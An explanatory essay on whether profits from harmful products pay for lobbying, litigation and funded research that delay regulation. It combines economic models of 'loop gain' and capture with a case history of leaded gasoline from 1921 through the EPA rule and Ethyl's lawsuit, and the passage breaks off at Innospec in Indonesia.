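# How profits from harmful products pay for political power that delays correction

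## The claim and the terms it uses

A company that sells a harmful product can spend part of its profit on influencing the lawmakers, regulators and judges who might restrict the product. If the spending delays a restriction, the company earns from the product for longer and has more money to spend on the next delay. People have told this story about leaded gasoline, cigarettes and social media, among other products. The general claim is that profit and delay reinforce each other.

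*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, by the economist Zingales (2017), gives the closest published statement of the loop. It describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which firms use money to gain political power and then use that power to make money. Zingales argued that the circle could strengthen as a firm comes to dominate its market, because the firm then has more means to influence government and more to fear from it. The East India Company, for example, began in 1600 with a 15-year charter and used lobbying, bribes and a loan to the British Treasury to keep a trading monopoly in some goods until 1833. But Zingales was writing about market power, which a firm can hold while selling a harmless product, and he did not think the circle was inevitable. Much depends on the press, the courts and campaign finance laws, and American reformers curbed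 an earlier round of corporate power between 1900 and 1940.

In *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics*, Rimányi, Quick and colleagues (2024) examined the pattern as a public health problem. They define a market-driven epidemic as one in which people consume more and more of a harmful product while its makers advertise it aggressively, play down the harm and resist attempts to reduce it. Their account includes the resistance but omits the feedback, and they do not measure whether the profits from one year of delay pay for the next year's resistance.

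### Four links

Stated in full, the claim has four links:

1. A harmful product earns a profit.
2. The company turns some of the profit into political spending.
3. The spending lengthens the correction lag.
4. The longer lag brings more profit, some of which pays for more political spending.

Correction means a binding change that ends or sharply reduces a product's harm, such as a ban, a safety rule, a tax or a court order. A law that takes a poisonous additive off the market is a correction, but a company's promise to study the additive is not. The correction lag is the time between credible evidence of harm and correction. If credible evidence appears in 1990 and a ban comes in 2005, the lag is fifteen years. Political spending is money a company spends to influence public decisions, including spending on lobbying, campaigns, lawsuits against rules, research and public relations.

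Any link can fail while the others hold. A profitable company may decide not to fight. Rimányi and colleagues note, for example, that an executive at Kraft Foods led an initiative in the mid-2000s that ended the company's marketing in schools. Delay can also be a bad investment, because legal claims accumulate while sales continue. American drug distributors eventually paid more than $25 billion to settle lawsuits over prescription opioids.

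Whether the loop matters in practice depends partly on the value of delay and the yearly chance of correction. The value of delay is the extra profit a firm expects from postponing correction. For a product that makes $200 million a year in profit, a $10 million campaign is worth paying for if it raises the chance of one more year on the market by more than five percentage points. The yearly chance of correction is the probability that correction happens in a given year if it has not happened already. At a steady 10% a year, the average wait is ten years, and if political spending cuts the chance to 5%, the average wait doubles to twenty.

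Loop gain is the further delay that a firm can buy with the profits from one extra year of delay. With a gain of 0.5, the profits from one extra year pay for another six months, the profits from those six months pay for three more, and the total approaches two years, including the first. With a gain above 1, each round of delay is longer than the last, and the total grows without limit. The loop could therefore exist but add little delay. Most of the important disagreement is about the size of the gain, not whether companies lobby.

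### The tools

Lobbying means putting a company's case to officials, directly or through hired specialists. In the United States, where disclosure rules are unusually strict, it is the largest category of political spending that researchers can easily count. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, put the total at $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year over the preceding decade. Political action committees, the regulated funds through which companies and other groups give, donated $200 million to $250 million a year to candidates. Chung, Cullerton and Lacy-Nichols (2024) added up federal lobbying by four industries from 1998 to 2020 and found $1.15 billion for makers of ultraprocessed food, $817 million for gambling, $755 million for tobacco and $541 million for alcohol. These sums are good evidence that the companies spend money on political activity, but not that the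 activity worked.

Some lobbying provides information rather than trying to buy a favour. Officials often know less than the industry does, and some of what lobbyists tell them is true and useful. Some of lobbying's value comes from personal contacts, which companies acquire by hiring former officials. Researchers call the movement of people between government and industry jobs the revolving door.

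Campaign money is spent on elections. A super PAC is a US campaign committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it acts independently of candidates. A company that is barred from giving a senator $10 million can therefore give it to a super PAC that runs advertisements for the senator. According to Bombardini and Trebbi, 83 super PACs spent $60 million in 2010, and close to 2,400 spent just over $800 million in the 2018 elections. Some nonprofit groups may also spend money on politics without naming their donors, and reporters call this "dark money".

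Companies also challenge rules in court. A lawsuit can be worth its cost even if the company loses, provided that the rule is suspended in the meantime or the suit deters other governments. *The Political Determinants of Oral Health Inequalities*, a 2025 study of six public-health policies, lists legal challenges intended to delay a policy among the common barriers. *Corporate activities that influence population health*, a 2024 review, reports that the tactics of the companies it studied included threatening to sue and offering to regulate themselves in place of law.

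Funded research works more slowly, by influencing what officials and the public believe. Rimányi and colleagues cite a review of studies on sugary drinks in which only 1 of 26 industry-funded studies found a significant link to obesity and diabetes, while 33 of 34 independent studies found harm. Chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, but sponsors need not have faked data to produce it. They can influence results by choosing which questions to fund. Public relations covers advertising, media campaigns and ostensibly independent groups that repeat a company's arguments.

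Preemption is different because it is something companies spend money to obtain. It occurs when a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules, as when a state legislature forbids its cities to tax sugary drinks. An industry facing dozens of local campaigns can end them all with one victory at the higher level. Preemption can also serve the public if the higher level sets a strong rule for everyone.

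In *Corporate Political Activity* (2023), Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues compared the tobacco, alcohol, gambling and ultraprocessed food industries and found much the same strategies in all four. They conclude that governments should treat this political activity as a corruption of democracy. That is a judgement about legitimacy, and their catalogue of tactics doesn't measure how long the tactics delay correction.

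### Why the link from spending to delay is the hardest to prove

Company accounts record profits, and disclosure filings record at least part of the spending. To show that spending caused delay, a researcher needs a date that nobody can look up: the date on which correction would have come if the company had spent nothing. This is the missing counterfactual. In symbols,

extra lag = observed lag − lag without the spending,

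and only the first term on the right is observable. Take prescription opioids in the United States. Rural doctors warned the maker of OxyContin about overdoses in 1997, and prescribing peaked in 2011, fourteen years later. If an industry with no political budget would have faced the same turn after ten years, the money accounts for four of them. If the turn would have come after three, the money accounts for eleven. The historical record looks the same either way. Bombardini and Trebbi call working out what officials would have done without the firm's influence "the crux" of research on lobbying.

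Lags also have many other causes, such as slow science. A British diabetologist proposed in 1957 that sugar contributed to heart disease, and nearly five decades passed before large trials confirmed the link. Rimányi and colleagues studied three cases with delays of one to five decades, and they attribute much of the delay to the time researchers needed to gather evidence. However, the period they measure differs from the correction lag. It starts when someone first suspects harm, before the evidence is credible, and ends when consumption peaks, which may happen without any binding rule. American sugar consumption, for example, began to fall in 1999, after alarming research on obesity and a public petition.

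Victims are often scattered. Engstrom (2013) restates the classic argument that concentrated and diffuse costs create unequal stakes. A company that would lose $100 million under a rule has a strong reason to fight it, while ten million people who would each gain $20 may never hear of it, even though their combined gain is twice as large. Procedure also takes time. EEB's *Four years later* (2026), from a European network of environmental campaigners, gives 2.5 years as the normal time from identifying a dangerous chemical to restricting it in the European Union, and complains that the authorities often take longer. If people enjoy the product, a politician who restricts it will also annoy voters as well as the manufacturer. Jonathan Quick, one of the researchers behind the work on market-driven epidemics, told Brownell (2024), in *Do ‘market driven epidemics’ drive your food choices?*, that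 the pattern starts with something "that humans like".

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) also attributes delay to the novelty of some problems and to many institutions' habit of favouring the status quo. Two of its contributors examined 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four cases in which governments had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist. This finding weakens one defence of delay, that early warnings are sometimes wrong and waiting avoids needless rules. It does not give an error rate, because some of the other 84 cases were still undecided and some had never led to regulation.

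Subtracting these ordinary causes from the observed lag does not show how much of the delay is due to money, because money affects the causes too. Science stays uncertain for longer if an industry pays for most of the research, as happened for decades with leaded gasoline. Users like a product more after years of advertising, and procedures slow down when each step draws a lawsuit. A researcher will therefore underestimate the loop's strength by counting all scientific uncertainty as natural, or overestimate it by counting all of it as manufactured.

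Other problems also affect the data. Companies often want nothing to happen, and a bill that never comes to a vote leaves no visible change in the law. Companies also tend to spend most when correction looks close, so heavy spending may precede early correction, and a naive comparison would suggest that lobbying speeds up regulation. They also use many tools at once, and Jaenecke and Lacy-Nichols (2026), in *Rethinking revolving door research*, consider it rare for any single activity to be the "smoking gun" behind a decision. Results also depend on when they are measured. *Alcohol industry involvement in policymaking*, a 2018 review, found that some companies lost early rounds but got their way later by persisting.

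Companies can be expected to spend heavily on lobbying even if it has only a tiny effect on any one decision. The economist Kang estimated that lobbying money barely changes a bill's chance of becoming law but returns 137% to 152% on average, because the average policy was worth over $500 million to the group that lobbied on it. Large budgets are therefore not enough to show that lobbying has a large effect on individual decisions.

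No single method gets round all this, and each kind of evidence bears on different links.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models | How the four links fit together, and when loop gain would exceed 1 | Real firms may not meet the assumptions |
| Court records and company papers | What executives knew, what they paid for and what they hoped to delay | Intending a delay is not the same as causing one, and lawsuits bring out the worst cases |
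| Statistics on many firms or bills | The average effect of spending on decisions | Firms choose when to spend, and much spending goes unreported |
| Comparisons between countries or products | How soon correction came where industry was weaker | Countries differ in many other ways |
| AI companies' political record | Whether a young industry spends, and what it has won so far | Too few years have passed to measure a lag |
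| Tests of AI systems | Whether AI can run a business or change people's minds | A test is much simpler than a market or a legislature |

### Influence, capture and entrenchment

A company has influence if it wins some decisions that it would otherwise have lost, such as when a bill it opposes dies in committee or a rule arrives two years late. Entrenchment is much stronger: a position stays protected even after most voters and officials want it changed. The sociologist Paul Starr told DiMaggio, in *Democracy’s Long Game*, that ordinary politics deals in reversible policies, so the losers can try again later. In the politics of entrenchment, the losers have good reason to think they may not recover for a very long time.

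The survival of a policy does not by itself prove that it is entrenched. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) uses the example of Social Security, the American public pension. If it has lasted because voters still want it, it is no more entrenched than the law against murder. It is entrenched if a present majority would not enact it again but an organised group of beneficiaries blocks any change. The same test applies to harmful products. A legal product with millions of contented users may be a public-health disaster without being entrenched. The best evidence of whether it is entrenched comes from the period after public opinion has turned against it.

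Levinson and Sachs also show that a law can entrench a policy without constitutional change, either by strengthening the groups that will later defend it or by moving the decision to a friendlier body. Preemption can do both, because it shifts power away from the cities or states most inclined to act and gives the industry time to grow. Entrenchment therefore does not require a loop gain above 1, and one well-chosen victory might be enough.

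Capture, which falls between the two, means that a regulator or legislature serves the industry it should oversee. An example is a drug agency that repeatedly approves the products of the largest company it regulates against the evidence. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, also requires that the industry brought this about by its own intent and action. That condition is demanding, and Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, objects that researchers have often looked no further than a match between policy and what industry wants, although industry and the public sometimes want the same thing.

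Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, treats capture as a matter of degree and suggests measuring it by how far policy departs from what the statutes intend. This measure is workable for agencies but fails where the industry helped to write the statute, as it often would in a loop that runs through campaign money. The Tobin Project, an American research organisation, considers completely captured regulators rare, if they exist at all.

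### AI-run firms

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI systems make most operating and strategic decisions, whoever legally owns it. An online shop would qualify if an AI system chose the stock, set the prices, hired the contractors and decided whether to expand, even if a person owned it and only collected the dividends. A company that sells AI is not necessarily AI-run, because human executives may still decide what to build, how much to charge and which politicians to support. When those executives give money to a super PAC, they are doing what oil and tobacco executives have done, and their success or failure is evidence about companies with human managers. Finding out whether the loop would run faster with AI systems making the decisions requires separate evidence.

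## Economic models of profit, influence and delay

How hard a company fights correction depends on how much it expects to earn from delay. A short formula with invented numbers illustrates which quantities matter most.

### The value of delay

Suppose a product earns a profit of π a year, and that correction, when it comes, ends the profit for good. Let h be the yearly chance of correction, g the growth rate of profit, and r the discount rate, meaning the rate at which the firm marks down money it will receive later. If h + r is larger than g, the expected value of the product to the firm is

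π / (h + r − g).

The chance of correction works like an extra discount rate, because the firm values a profit less if it may never arrive, just as it does if the profit will arrive late.

Take a product that earns $100 million a year, with h = 0.20, r = 0.05 and no growth. It is worth $400 million. If a political campaign lowers the yearly chance of correction to h′ = 0.15, the value rises to $500 million. The firm gains from the campaign as long as the yearly cost stays below the share

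(h − h′) / (h + r − g)

of its profit, which here is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. At exactly 20% the firm keeps $80 million a year, which at the lower risk is worth $400 million, so it breaks even. Growth raises this ceiling quickly.

| Yearly growth in profit | Value without the campaign | Value with the campaign, before its cost | Break-even share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400 million | $500 million | 20% |
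| 10% | $667 million | $1 billion | 33% |
| 15% | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% |
| 18% | $1.43 billion | $5 billion | 71% |

The value with the campaign becomes infinite at 20% growth, and the value without it becomes infinite at 25%, where g equals h + r. These results are impossible, and they arise because the formula assumes that growth never slows. A product whose profits grew by 20% a year for ever would eventually outgrow the whole economy. In practice, growth slows as the market fills up or rivals move in.

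Temporary growth is a more realistic assumption. If profits grow at 30% a year for five years and then stay flat, the product is worth about $1.08 billion without the campaign and $1.47 billion with it. The break-even share rises only from 20% to 27%, but the value of the delay almost quadruples, from $100 million to $390 million. Growth rates will also matter for AI-run firms, which might grow very fast.

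### Loop gain

The break-even share is a ceiling on what a firm would willingly pay. How much delay the money buys is a separate matter, and loop gain depends on both. Call the gain k. With the later rounds of delay added in, a single year becomes

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

years, if k is below 1. Suppose a firm earns $200 million a year, puts a tenth of that into political spending, and has to spend $50 million for each year of delay. Then k is 20/50, or 0.4, and one year turns into 1.67 years, or about twenty months.

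The gain, k, would rise from 0.4 to 1 in about ten years if profits grew by 10% a year and the price of delay stayed at $50 million. But the price will probably rise too, because companies first win over the lawmakers who are easiest to persuade, and opponents organise as the harm becomes better known.

The claim that profits pay for delay also has a gap. A firm that can borrow does not need last year's profit to fund a worthwhile campaign, and having plenty of cash gives it no reason to fund a useless one. If credit were perfect, only the profits that the firm still hoped to earn would matter, not past profits. In practice, lenders are more cautious, and managers often find it easier to spend cash they already hold. Profit therefore matters partly as a source of funds and partly as a motive, and the feedback loop between profit and delay is weaker if profit is mostly a motive.

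### Few gainers and many losers

An older school of political scientists expected the public to win most such fights. Arthur Bentley, writing in 1908, described a town where a few owners of heavy wagons were wrecking the roads. He thought the taxpayers were bound to win and make the owners fit wider tires, even if many taxpayers had never heard of the dispute. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, disagreed with Bentley and with later writers who believed that people who needed an organisation would form one.

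Scattered victims each have little at stake, and Olson argued that they can also benefit without contributing. Suppose two million people each lose $50 a year to a harmful product, and a $1 million campaign would end the harm. Together they would save $100 million in the first year, a hundred times what the campaign cost. But each would save $50 whether or not they had contributed, and no single contribution would decide the result, so a self-interested person would leave it to others. If three firms make the product and each would lose $30 million if the campaign succeeded, any one of them would pay for the entire opposing campaign.

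Large groups can overcome the free-rider problem if they have another source of money. Pecorino (2015), in *Olson's Logic of Collective Action at fifty*, emphasised one such source, the "byproduct mechanism", in which a firm sells an ordinary product and uses the profit to provide something that benefits a whole group. A company selling a harmful product already has this source, and each sale helps to fund the industry's defence. The victims usually have nothing to sell, so they can't raise money this way.

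Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, turned this reasoning into a theory of government. Stigler argued that regulation is usually acquired by an industry and works mainly for its benefit. The standard example was the quota on imported oil, which cost American consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. The refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share it with every new company that entered the business.

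Stigler's evidence on trucks shows that an industry gets less from government when it faces organised opponents. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, and railroads, which were losing freight to them, influenced some of the rules. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states the limits were looser where more farmers owned trucks, where the railroads specialised in long hauls that trucks could not yet match, and where the roads were better.

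Stigler's general rule is too strong. A critic writing in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, and Stigler himself conceded that some regulation burdens the regulated industry, giving the example of heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Since whiskey is a harmful product, harmful products may be among the exceptions. A tax can also give the government a reason to keep the product on sale. Pond and Lee (2025), in *Antitrust and corporate taxation*, expect politicians to be more lenient in competition policy toward firms that bring in more tax revenue, and the same motive could make politicians reluctant to ban a heavily taxed product.

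Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, explains why a small group does not always win. Both sides apply political pressure, in amounts that depend partly on the deadweight cost, the part of the losers' loss that nobody gains. If a product earns its maker $100 million and costs everyone else $110 million, the deadweight cost is $10 million and the two sides have similar stakes. If the harm grows to $500 million, the losers have five times as much at stake as the maker. In Becker's model, a higher deadweight cost discourages pressure from the favoured group and encourages it from the losers.

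This should limit loop gain, because delay allows the harm to grow and so strengthens the opposition. But the limit may be loose, because Becker's result also depends on how efficiently each group turns effort into pressure. If scattered victims are a tenth as efficient as the company, they exert less pressure even with five times as much at stake.

### Why policies persist

Coate and Morris (1995) pointed out in *Policy Persistence* that beneficiaries' defense of a policy only partly explains why it lasts. If the beneficiaries are strong enough to keep the policy, they should have been strong enough to obtain it in the first place, so the policy's history would make no difference. Something must happen after the policy begins that makes them fight harder.

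Their answer is that firms make investments they cannot recover. In their model, a firm can work in either of two lines of business, one of them favoured by a government policy, and it pays a cost each time it switches. Suppose the firm earns $50 million in the ordinary line and $70 million in the favoured line with the policy in place, and each switch costs $15 million. Before the firm has moved, the policy is worth 70 − 15 − 50 = $5 million to it. Once it has moved, losing the policy would mean paying to move back, so keeping the policy is worth 70 + 15 − 50 = $35 million, an increase of twice the switching cost.

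The price of official support falls at the same time. Coate and Morris assume a policymaker who cares about both the country's wealth and personal gain, and who wants compensation for supporting a wasteful policy. Suppose the policy costs citizens $45 million a year, and the policymaker will accept $2 of national loss for each $1 received. Before the firm moves, it would gain only $5 million from the policy, so the net waste is $40 million and the firm would have to offer $20 million, far more than its gain. After the firm has moved, ending the policy would also force it to pay for moving back. This reduces the net waste to $10 million, so an offer of $5 million is enough to persuade the policymaker to keep a policy they would have refused to introduce.

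For a harmful product, the equivalent investments are factories, supply contracts and equipment that works only with that product. Each year of delay lets the company and its customers make more of these investments. The loop can therefore grow stronger even if profits stay flat, partly for the legitimate reason that a later ban costs more to carry out. The effect disappears if switching is free, and it depends on the assumption that only the firm can lobby. Coate and Morris say that in their model, policies that reduce total wealth would not pass if citizens also organised.

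### The Medici vicious circle

Zingales's Medici vicious circle combines these elements, though he described it without equations. Whether it develops depends on the main source of political power (such as elections or control of the army), the dominant ideology, the press, the courts and campaign finance laws.

Zingales hoped for a "goldilocks" balance, with a state strong enough to enforce property rights and resist companies but too weak to plunder them.

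A firm can gain some influence without spending money, because officials may hope to work for it one day. That hope gives the firm more influence if it looks likely to survive. Zingales observed that at the height of the financial crisis, Citigroup could not credibly offer future jobs because it might fail, while JP Morgan looked safe. The feedback between profit and influence can therefore also work against a firm. If a company seems likely to lose its main product, it has less to offer officials, which makes correction even more likely.

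Firms' visible spending is tiny compared with the break-even shares above. In 2014, Google spent $16 million on lobbying, or 0.02% of its $80 billion revenue. Zingales suggested that companies need to spend little because the opposition is so disorganised, or because officials already know that crossing big business could ruin their career prospects after they leave office. Lobbying totals also leave out much of firms' political activity. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) includes charitable giving, political connections and the mobilisation of employees among the less visible channels. More money might also have bought very little, a question for the statistical studies of returns to lobbying.

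If political influence is this cheap, a large firm could afford it many times over, and one more year of profit would hardly affect its ability to pay. That counts against a strong loop in which each year's earnings pay for the next year's delay. A small firm, or one facing a ruinous lawsuit, might depend more on the extra profit. Secrecy can be even cheaper than political influence. Zingales cites DuPont, which polluted the water near a West Virginia factory and put off liability for more than thirty years by hiding information and relying on trade-secret law.

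The step from market power to political spending is easier to test than the rest of the circle. In a competitive market, firms that win a favour from government may lose the benefit by undercutting one another's prices. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2025), in *Political Power and Market Power*, reasoned that firms that merge can stop competing with each other on price and keep the gain, so they should lobby more. In American data, merging firms increased their lobbying spending by 15% to 35%, or $70,000 to $180,000 a year for a typical firm. The increases lasted, and trade associations also spent more. There was weaker evidence that campaign contributions rose.

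Those amounts are modest, and they measure spending, not delay. Firms may also choose to merge when they already expect trouble from regulators, which could itself explain the extra spending. McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, looked for a link between economic concentration and lobbying and found none. Both results could be true, since lobbying could rise after mergers without being higher in concentrated industries generally, but together they leave this step of the circle in doubt.

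### A feedback loop with a limit

In *Market Competition and Political Influence*, Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022) modeled this cycle mathematically and found that profit and political protection reinforce each other, up to a point. The model has two firms, a leader with better technology and a follower, and one policymaker who wants money. The policymaker can shut the follower out by setting a technical standard that only the leader meets. In return, the leader pays the policymaker a fixed share of the protection's value, which is the difference between the leader's profit as a monopolist and its profit with a competitor.

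Each period runs as follows:

1. The leader decides whether to pay for a one-step improvement in its technology.
2. The policymaker decides whether to protect the leader.
3. The firms compete, or the leader sells alone.
4. If the follower was allowed to compete, it catches up by one step. If not, it stays where it was.

At first the two kinds of power reinforce each other. A small lead makes protection possible, protection stops the follower from learning, and the lead grows.

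But a bigger lead makes protection less valuable, because the leader could beat its competitor anyway. Suppose the policymaker takes half of the value of protection. When the firms are close, the leader might earn $100 million alone and $60 million with competition, so protection is worth $40 million and the policymaker collects $20 million. Later, when the leader is far ahead, it might earn $120 million alone and $108 million with competition. Protection is then worth $12 million, and the policymaker's cut falls to $6 million.

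The policymaker can see this coming and has a remedy, which is to withdraw protection for a period and let the follower catch up. If one year of competition would raise her cut from $6 million to $8 million a year from then on, a patient policymaker gives up the $6 million. In the notation of Callander and colleagues, she waits whenever

π_P(l, f) < δ π_P(l, f + 1),

where π_P is her payment, l and f are the technology levels of the leader and the follower, and δ measures how much she values next year's money compared with this year's.

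The leader also foresees that one more improvement would end its protection, and a protected monopoly with older technology is worth more to it than a better product with a competitor. So it stops investing just short of the point at which the policymaker would open the market. Its lead stops growing, the policymaker never has to carry out her threat, and the payments continue. In this model innovation would bring competition back, whereas economists usually expect firms to innovate to escape competition.

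The loop in this model is bounded only in the sense that the leader's technological advantage stops growing. The leader's protection is permanent, and the public is left with a monopoly that no longer improves.

The outcome is different in a variation of the model where the follower gives up for good after being shut out for a certain number of periods. The policymaker then has to reopen the market now and then to keep the follower in business, and these periods of competition push both firms to invest. The follower eventually leaves anyway, and the leader becomes a monopolist that has advanced technology and needs no protection. An outsider would think the leader had won on merit, although political favours had helped it at each stage.

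In both versions the policymaker has her own interests, and the firm does not simply buy her. In *Competition and Political Power*, Ducci and Miller argue that the greater danger is politicians capturing large firms. A politician can seek favours from one large company by threatening a single set of managers, but would have to pressure a thousand owners to get them from a thousand small businesses. Small firms can lobby together through a trade association, but the association does not help a politician threaten them all at once. Ducci and Miller warn that giving antitrust officials more power over large firms may make the problem worse, because that power can also be used as a threat. Their argument is theoretical. For a harmful product, this kind of capture could shorten or lengthen the correction lag, because a politician with power over a company might force it to change or might leave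 it alone in exchange for support.

### How well the assumptions fit harmful products

The assumption that losers are scattered and unorganised fits many harmful products well. Air pollution and unhealthy food impose small costs or risks on millions of people, most of whom will never know whether they were affected. The assumption fits less well where the harm falls on an organised group, such as the workers in one plant, or on a party with money and lawyers, such as an insurer or a state government that pays the medical bills.

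Most democracies have more than one policymaker, so correction can come from a legislature, an agency, a court or another level of government. If four such bodies each have about a 5% chance of acting in a given year, their combined chance is roughly 20%, and a company that completely wins over one of them lowers it only to 15%, as in the first example. This is a strong reason to expect a low loop gain where power is divided. It also helps explain the appeal of preemption.

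Callander and colleagues' model has other features that do not carry over directly. The policymaker never faces an election, nobody is injured, and the favour a company buys is the exclusion of a competitor. The closest match is a harmful product with a safer substitute. If the rules keep the substitute off the market, its makers cannot improve it, and officials can truthfully say that no good alternative exists. More often, the company wants the government to leave its product alone. A self-interested politician would then collect the most by postponing the decision year after year, because a ban would end the payments and permanent immunity would end the need for them. The East India Company's repeated renewals fit that pattern, although one case can't confirm it.

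The value-of-delay formula assumes that the yearly chance of correction is constant, but evidence of harm usually builds up over time. If that chance rises each year, later profits are less likely to arrive, and the formula overstates what the product is worth. The formula also assumes that correction costs the firm nothing beyond future profits. If each year of sales instead adds $50 million in damages, which the firm must pay when correction arrives, then with h = 0.20 and r = 0.05 that future bill is worth h/(h + r), or 80%, of its face value today. A year's profit of $100 million is therefore worth only $60 million. At $125 million in damages a year, the firm gains nothing by staying on the market.

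Damages should therefore weaken the loop if the firm expects to pay them. But a company can go bankrupt before it has to pay, and shareholders usually keep the dividends they have already received. Its managers may also have retired by then, so delay can be worth more to them than to the company.

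## Leaded gasoline: court records and company papers

Americans could buy leaded gasoline for their cars from 1923 until the end of 1995. The companies behind it left contracts and letters that show what they knew and what they paid for. In a later case involving Indonesia, a judge found that a manufacturer's payments had delayed the country's move away from leaded gasoline.

### Worker deaths and a federal inquiry

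In December 1921, engineers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped engine knock, the badly timed burning of fuel that limits an engine's power. Kovarik (2005) points out in *ETHYL* that other additives also worked, and at least one was technically better, but a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead would treat a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, calculated in 1923 that the company could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and earn three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

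The first warnings about leaded gasoline came before it went on sale. In October 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". A division director there advised against a government study, which might take a year, and preferred to rely on industry data. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont, a partner in the project, about the health effects, Midgley replied that nobody had collected experimental data.

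General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the question. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces the contract through three versions. In September 1923 the Bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to General Motors for comment. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, the new joint company that sold the additive, also obtained the right to approve them.

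In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers who processed the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days, and 35 others developed tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau announced that the danger to the public was "seemingly remote". New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales anyway. The companies had paid for a favourable report, but at this stage it did little to delay restrictions.

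The industry also had help from a scientist who appeared to be independent. The *American Journal of Public Health* ran an unsigned editorial vouching for the "complete safety" of leaded gasoline. Rosner (2026), who testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead and asbestos, reports that its writer, Emery Hayhurst, was a paid consultant to the industry and sat on the journal's editorial committee.

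In May 1925 the Surgeon General brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington, and Ethyl suspended production for more than nine months. A committee of university scientists then tested 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers in Ohio. After seven months it found "no good grounds" for a ban. The committee also warned that wider use might cause slow, less obvious disease, and urged Congress to pay for further studies under the Surgeon General.

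Ethyl did not run the committee's study, so its money does not directly explain the 1926 decision. Congress never followed up on the study, and that failure mattered more.

### Kehoe's rule and Patterson's challenge

The industry's scientific consultant, Robert Kehoe, argued that the committee had found no evidence of immediate danger, so industry, not the public, should pay for any further research. Ethyl and its partners then funded Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe's position, which historians call the Kehoe paradigm, was that lead should stay in gasoline unless someone could show that it was harming the public. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had wanted the companies to prove the additive harmless before selling it.

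Kehoe's rule might have worked if his opponents had had their own laboratories. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) write that the lead industry was the main funder of research on lead and health and could stop scientists from publishing without its approval. Most studies published before the early 1970s therefore favoured the industry. Bridbord and Hanson drafted the first federal limits on lead in gasoline, so they took part in the dispute they describe.

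The Clean Air Act of 1970 came forty-four years after the committee's report, and it is unknown how much of that delay the industry-funded research caused. Before 1970 no federal agency had a clear duty to protect the public from environmental hazards. Doctors thought of childhood lead poisoning mainly as a problem of old paint, and they had little evidence of harm at levels too low to cause obvious symptoms. Industry money helped keep that evidence scarce, but so did Congress's failure to fund the committee's follow-up study. The companies could control the field cheaply because almost nobody else was paying for research.

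Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, documented how much industry, and leaded gasoline in particular, had raised lead levels in the environment and in people's bodies. Officials at the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought he was probably right, but they left his work out of their case for regulation because it was hard to connect the findings to a specific amount of lead in gasoline. The industry had also attacked the studies so prominently that officials feared a successful court challenge would bring down the whole rule. The industry's campaign therefore changed which evidence the government used, though nobody can say whether it delayed the rule.

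### The EPA rule and Ethyl's lawsuit

The EPA proposed its first health-based limit on lead in gasoline in February 1972. A lobbyist for a lead additive manufacturer offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary, and industry representatives met the head of the agency to discredit Bridbord. Companies warned that as many as 50 refineries might not survive, but only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule. The health department also fought the limit, partly because it had lost staff and authority to the EPA. Bridbord and Hanson believe the proposal would have stalled without the support of one senior official in the White House budget office.

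After criticism of the evidence, the EPA issued a revised proposal in January 1973. A lawsuit then helped speed up correction, though lawsuits can also slow it down. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, went to court, and in October the judges gave the EPA 30 days to decide. The agency issued the rule on 6 December 1973, aiming to cut lead emissions by 60–65% by 1980.

Ethyl sued, and in January 1975 a panel of three federal appeals judges set the EPA's limits aside. The full court restored them in March 1976 in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, and the limits took effect that year. The EPA had argued that the Clean Air Act allowed it to act without irrefutable proof of harm, so the decision was also a legal defeat for Kehoe's rule.

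The lawsuit against the EPA's rule caused the clearest delay in the American record. The full court ruled 27 months after the EPA issued the rule, so the lawsuit caused a delay of at most 27 months, or about 4% of the time between the 1924 deaths and the decision. The delay was still serious, because American cars emitted about 200,000 tons of lead a year in the early 1970s and the planned cut would remove 120,000 to 130,000 tons a year once complete. Some of that reduction would have happened without the rule, because new cars had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, and a separate EPA rule required lead-free fuel for them.

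According to Kovarik, leaded gasoline was off the American market by 1986, and a federal ban on its use in road vehicles took effect in 1996. The share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002, mostly because of the change in gasoline. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, attributes millions of premature deaths worldwide, as well as lower intelligence and heart disease, to a century of leaded fuel. That estimate covers all the harm, including harm that faster correction would not have prevented.

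### Innospec in Indonesia

Innospec, which traded as Octel until 2006, made tetraethyl lead at Ellesmere Port in north-west England. By 2001 the company was the only major manufacturer left. The additive brought in most of the company's income, but the United States and Europe had largely stopped using it in road fuel, and the few remaining customers would eventually stop too.

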